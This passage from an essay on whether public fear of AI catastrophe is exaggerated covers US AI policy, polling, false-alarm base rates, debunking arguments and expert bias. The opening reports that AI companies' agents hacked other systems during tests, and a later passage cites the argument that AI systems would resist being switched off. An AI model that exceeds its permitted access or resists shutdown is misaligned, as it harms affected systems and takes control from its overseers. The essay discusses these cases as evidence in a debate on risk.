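Nobody yet knows how firmly the Commission will use these powers. Reuters reported that after Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents hacked other systems during tests, the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could put such tests beyond its reach.

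The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and on 3 December the White House set deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards are settled. A company can meet the December deadline without making any system safer, though starting with auditors may be sensible because hiring takes time.

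The accord came only weeks after the resignations. Alarm may have led to action, as it did when Ebola led to the WHO's emergencies programme, or officials may have wanted credit for responding. How the companies behave after news coverage fades will be better evidence than the signatures.

### What each side makes of the pattern

The public seems worried about AI catastrophe when pollsters ask about it directly, but seems to give it low priority. Action to prevent it is growing but is still small compared with the money going into AI. It is harder to say whether the public's probability estimates are too high or too low. The typical American puts the chance of human extinction from any cause at 5%, which is no higher than the typical AI researcher's estimate for AI alone but far above the superforecasters' estimate.

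People who think the fear is exaggerated can argue that polling creates much of it. Few people mention AI until a pollster brings up the end of humanity, and many then say they are concerned because the outcome would be terrible. If so, the low priority people give AI better reflects their views, and governments should not base costly rules on the 73%. But if voters give AI catastrophe almost no weight when they choose between issues, it is hard to also accuse them of panic.

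Those who think the danger is neglected see the same gap as proof of their case. A quarter of voters expect extinction but don't rank it among their top two issues, much as Californians fear earthquakes but go without insurance. This argument assumes that people mean what they say. Someone who really thought AI was likely to kill their children would probably rank it above the price of groceries, so some of the 27% may have answered without much conviction.

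Voters could also take the danger seriously and still rank it low, because a voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI gains nothing by voting on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

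## Whether psychological bias tells us the true size of the risk

Polls can show how many people fear AI catastrophe, and experiments can suggest why, but neither measures the danger itself. People who think the fear is exaggerated can argue that most new hazards people dreaded turned out smaller than feared, so AI probably will too. Or they can argue that the fear deserves little trust because it comes from how people's minds work, which philosophers call a debunking argument. Unlike a debunking argument, the argument from past alarms could at least produce an estimate of the risk.

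### Which alarms to count

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. A doctor who sees a patient with a cough can start from the share of coughing patients who have pneumonia. To do the same for AI, someone has to choose past alarms that resemble the one about AI and count how many were justified, and the result depends heavily on who does the choosing.

The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, published *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a list of cases in which it believed people had exaggerated a small risk or warned of one that did not exist. Anyone who takes a base rate from it will conclude that alarms are nearly always false. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published a collection with the opposite slant. In every case, authorities had received early warnings of a hazard and done nothing. According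 to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions but got no suitable ones. Neither list can show how often alarms are right, because the compilers chose the cases by their outcomes.

Lists of disasters also make the warnings look clearer than they were. Yudkowsky's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. There had been signs of trouble with the seals, but preventing the disaster would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious at the time. He also described an experiment based on a real lawsuit. A city had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood, and participants judged whether it should have. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too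 unlikely to need precautions. Among those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% thought it had been so likely that the city was negligent. Telling people to avoid hindsight made no difference.

A fairer list would include alarms whether or not they proved justified. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to this when he used later evidence to judge 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had collected. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in a magazine linked to its publisher. That makes 58% of the warnings valid, but even if the 31 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. People may also have overestimated dangers that were real, so someone could accept Mazur's count and still believe that most fears are exaggerated.

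### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner carried out the most thorough check of the claim that governments often regulate imaginary dangers. Writing for the European Environment Agency, they searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They then compared each case with the scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

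They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose it. Only four of the 88 passed. Counting the verdicts in their full list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
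| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the false alarms were the swine flu of 1976, doubts about the safety of irradiated food, and a corn disease. The American government had more corn planted in 1971 because it expected the disease to ruin much of the harvest again, but this did not happen. Hansen and Tickner thought officials could hardly have known better in some of these cases. Saccharin did cause bladder cancer in rats, and only later research suggested that the mechanism behind those cancers does not operate in humans.

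Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had cited as false alarms, and judged that only four were. This weakens the critics' argument, because they had chosen the cases themselves. Of the 28 cases taken at least partly from the American Council on Science and Health's list, Hansen and Tickner judged two to be false alarms and six to be real risks. But we can't infer from the review how often alarms in general prove false, because the 88 cases weren't a sample of all alarms.

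The definition also suits a question about regulation better than one about fear. Hansen and Tickner left out the MMR vaccine because no government restricted it, although many frightened parents refused it and large studies found no link with autism. In a study of whether public fears are usually justified, the MMR scare would count as a false alarm. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 unsettled cases were harmless, false alarms would make up 47 of the 88 cases, or 53% rather than 5%.

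Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He welcomed the idea of counting but thought the method labelled many very uncertain risks as real. For example, regulators often assume the worst plausible exposure to a chemical to be safe, and the review treated such assumptions as facts. It also treated statistical associations between substances and diseases as proof of causation. If Cox is right, the review required much stronger proof to call an alarm false than to call a risk real, so it would have found few false alarms however many there were.

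Love Canal may be an example, since Hansen and Tickner list it as a real risk even though the evidence is inconclusive. They acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published all their verdicts so that others could check them. Scientists disagree in a similar way about whole fields. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replies to researchers who had argued that epidemiology is especially prone to false alarms, and it objects that the processes that produce false alarms can also hide real dangers.

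A risk can be real but exaggerated, so even a perfect count of real and imaginary risks would not show whether most hazards prove smaller than people feared. Acid rain counts as real because it harmed some highly sensitive forests, such as high-elevation spruce and fir in the eastern United States. But most American forests were not known to have suffered, so anyone who feared for all of them overestimated the damage.

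A hazard may also turn out small because fear led people to reduce it. In the late 1970s American scientists worried that nitrites in bacon could form substances that cause cancer. The government made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the reaction, and the nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level. Critics later called the worry unfounded.

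Most of the 88 cases concerned chemicals, foods and medicines, which are poor guides to AI catastrophe. Ozone depletion and global warming are closer in scale, and both were real. But two cases are too few to provide a base rate, and neither involved a technology that might act against the people who made it. Even if 95% of comparable alarms had been false, the alarm about AI would still have a 5% chance of being real, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

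### What alarm is evidence of

The debunking argument does not need a list of past alarms, but it can prove less. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) illustrate this in *Debunking Debunking* with Carlos, who hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. When Carlos learns that Alice gives everyone an A, he loses his reason to think Bob is a good student but gains no reason to think Bob is a bad one. For that he would need different evidence, such as Bob failing an exam in another class.

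Learning that people would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous removes one reason to believe in the danger, but it gives no reason to believe that AI is safe.

Bourget and Mendelovici propose a test for when this happens. Something is evidence for a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, then gives the size of the revision.

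Suppose that someone puts the chance of catastrophe from a new technology at 2% before hearing what anyone else thinks. Suppose also that the public becomes alarmed about 90% of technologies that really are catastrophic and 60% of those that are not. Out of 1,000 technologies, 20 would be catastrophic and 980 would not. People would be alarmed about 18 of the 20 and 588 of the 980. The chance that an alarming technology is catastrophic is therefore

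0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) = 0.018 / 0.606 ≈ 3%

Alarm raises the estimate only from 2% to about 3%, because people are alarmed so often. If they were equally likely to be alarmed whether or not the danger was real, the estimate would stay at 2%. Alarm would lower the estimate only if people were less likely to be alarmed when the danger is real than when it isn't, and the research on dread gives no reason to think so.

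Debunking can still lower someone's estimate a good deal. A person who starts at 2% and believes that the public is alarmed about only 5% of harmless technologies would treat alarm as strong evidence and raise their estimate to about 27%. If they then learn that the true figure is 60%, they should lower their estimate to 3%, just above where they started. The drop is large because they had relied on other people's fear.

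Someone with other evidence for a belief need not change their mind on learning that a bias caused it. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine a girl called Gabby, who has an unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red because of a random cosmic event. She later sees many of these apples. The cosmic event is still the cause of her belief, but what she has seen justifies it. Similarly, a researcher may have first feared AI because of a film and since found better reasons. Showing that the film caused the fear would not weaken those reasons.

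Mazur's study is a rough test of whether public alarm indicates a real risk. Warnings that journalists or their sources had worked hard to publicise were no more or less likely to be valid than warnings that got routine coverage, so the amount of publicity was no evidence either way. But warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government official or an advocacy group. Warnings about AI are hard to classify this way because many come from respected scientists, but they concern systems that nobody has built and are not the results of ordinary research.

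Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that the reasoning used to discredit particular moral beliefs by tracing them to evolution also threatens moral beliefs in general. The forum post that blamed fear of AI on an inherited bias towards bad news has a similar problem. If that origin were enough to discredit a fear, it would also discredit the fear of house fires. The author needs a further reason to think that the bias misleads people about AI in particular.

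### What silence is evidence of

The argument that AI catastrophe is neglected has the same limit. Evidence of bias can show that the public's calm is a poor reason to feel safe, but not that the danger is large. Suppose people are so slow to notice unfamiliar dangers that they ignore 80% of catastrophic technologies and 80% of harmless ones. Their silence about a technology is then no evidence either way, and an estimated 2% chance that it is catastrophic stays at 2%. If they instead ignore 70% of the catastrophic ones and 90% of the harmless ones, their silence lowers the estimate to about 1.6%.

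Silence about a risk would be evidence that the risk is real only if people talked less about real dangers than imaginary ones. That can happen when those who know about a hazard hide it, as the tobacco companies did. But experiments on memory and floods cannot show that AI companies are doing this, because that would require evidence about the companies themselves.

Bias can also affect the danger itself, not just people's beliefs about it. If developers trust a system merely because they are used to it, as Critch feared, they may release it without testing it for long enough. Public fear could reduce the risk by making developers more careful. But we can know that overconfident developers make an accident more likely without knowing whether they raise its probability from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

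### Accusing the other side

Yudkowsky's chapter lists many biases that might lead people to underrate the risk of extinction, but he warned that knowing about biases is dangerous when people look for them only in those who disagree with them. He cited experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and reading both sides made their original views more extreme. Those who knew most about politics were more prone to these biases because they had more material for counterarguments. Learning about a new bias could have the same effect by giving people another objection to any argument they dislike.

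He recommended showing that an opponent has the facts wrong before explaining the error psychologically. If the opponent has made no factual errors, the psychology hardly matters. Hansen and Tickner roughly followed this order. They suggested that some companies deliberately complain of over-regulation to cast doubt on real risks, but they also examined the 88 cases one by one. Their suggestion about motives would have been much weaker without that work.

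Each side in the dispute over AI can explain the other's belief. Ng thought that praise and attention draw people towards alarm. Yampolskiy pointed to salaries and stock options, and also passed on the researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth. These explanations could each be true of some people, but a determined critic could trace almost any opinion about AI to vanity, money or fear.

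Some accusations of bias are reasonable, however. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen about a school music contest. A man in the audience says that Aksel played best, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. A listener can discount his opinion without first deciding who played best, because parents are known to be poor judges of their children. That would change if the father were a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism.

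An AI executive who says the company's products are safe is rather like the father, and so is the director of a charity that raises money by warning about extinction. Either might also have expert knowledge that partly makes up for the bias, but an outsider will find it hard to tell how much.

Ballantyne mainly worries that people are bad at judging who is biased. They judge other people's bias by behavior but their own by introspection, which rarely detects it. In one experiment, American and Canadian students saw President George W. Bush as more self-interested if they opposed the invasion of Iraq than if they supported it. People still see more bias in others than in themselves even after reading detailed reports of what the others were thinking.

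He compares this to flying a small plane at high altitude, where lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's reasoning without the pilot noticing. A pilot who knows this should not trust a calculation of the remaining fuel merely because it feels right, and needs an instrument that measures oxygen. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a test that does not rely on people's sense of their own fairness, such as the comparison of anonymous and public surveys that Kuran and Sunstein proposed. That comparison could not show whether researchers' private opinions are correct, however.

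### Biases that reach experts

Most research on the psychology of risk studies laypeople's quick ratings, often of a single word or phrase. Expert estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are supposed to rest on arguments, such as the claim that AI systems with many different goals would resist being switched off. Evidence that laypeople rate risks by how much they dread them does not refute that claim. Challenging it requires disputing the reasoning or testing how AI systems behave.

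But two researchers can accept the same argument and still put the risk at 5% and 50%, because each has to judge how likely its steps are. Bias can affect those judgments, and experts in other fields have made serious errors in both directions. Yudkowsky cites a study of 1,531 patients with a cough in which doctors were, on average, 88% confident that certain patients had pneumonia. Fewer than 20% of those patients had it. Physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but a reaction they had overlooked in one form of lithium raised the yield to fifteen. At least one person in the enlarged fallout zone died.

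Detail also sways experts. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Their estimate was significantly higher, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues made a similar mistake about extinction through loss of control.

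Overconfidence affects both sides, but it can matter more for one side's numbers. Suppose that an expert's argument has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and that without the argument the right estimate would be 2%. If the argument implies a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a listener should believe

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.2%

This is about 2,000 times the expert's figure. If the argument implies a 99% chance, the same correction lowers it to about 89%. Doubt about experts therefore makes a very low estimate much less reassuring but leaves a very high one alarming. However, this result depends on the assumed 2%, and someone who starts from one in a million would barely change the low estimate.

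### A record without extinctions

A correct prediction of the end of the world would leave nobody alive to look back on it, so every past prediction that people can examine must have failed. This is an observer selection effect, which occurs when the evidence people can see depends on their having survived to see it. People who doubt the danger sometimes cite these failures, but the effect makes them weaker evidence of safety.

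Suppose that the yearly chance of human extinction has been either 1% or 0.01% for the past century. Whichever figure is right, anyone who checks the record will find that humanity survived. On this view, that survival cannot help anyone tell which figure is right.

The usual reply is that survival was not guaranteed. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner before a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom shoot and miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe a hit, but still has excellent grounds to suspect that they missed on purpose. Humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving a century at the lower yearly risk and only a 37% chance at the higher one (0.99^100). Survival should therefore raise the odds of the lower figure against the higher one by a factor of about 2.7. Philosophers still disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this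 way.

Human extinction would leave no one to observe it, but researchers can study near misses, the extinction of other species, and disasters that killed many people but left survivors. Much of what counts as AI catastrophe would also leave survivors, including mass death short of extinction and some permanent losses of human control. The absence of such events from the record therefore counts as evidence in the usual way. There is little of it, because humans have lived with capable AI systems for only a few years, compared with some 300,000 years of volcanoes and asteroids, which give good reason to think that natural disasters rarely threaten the whole species.
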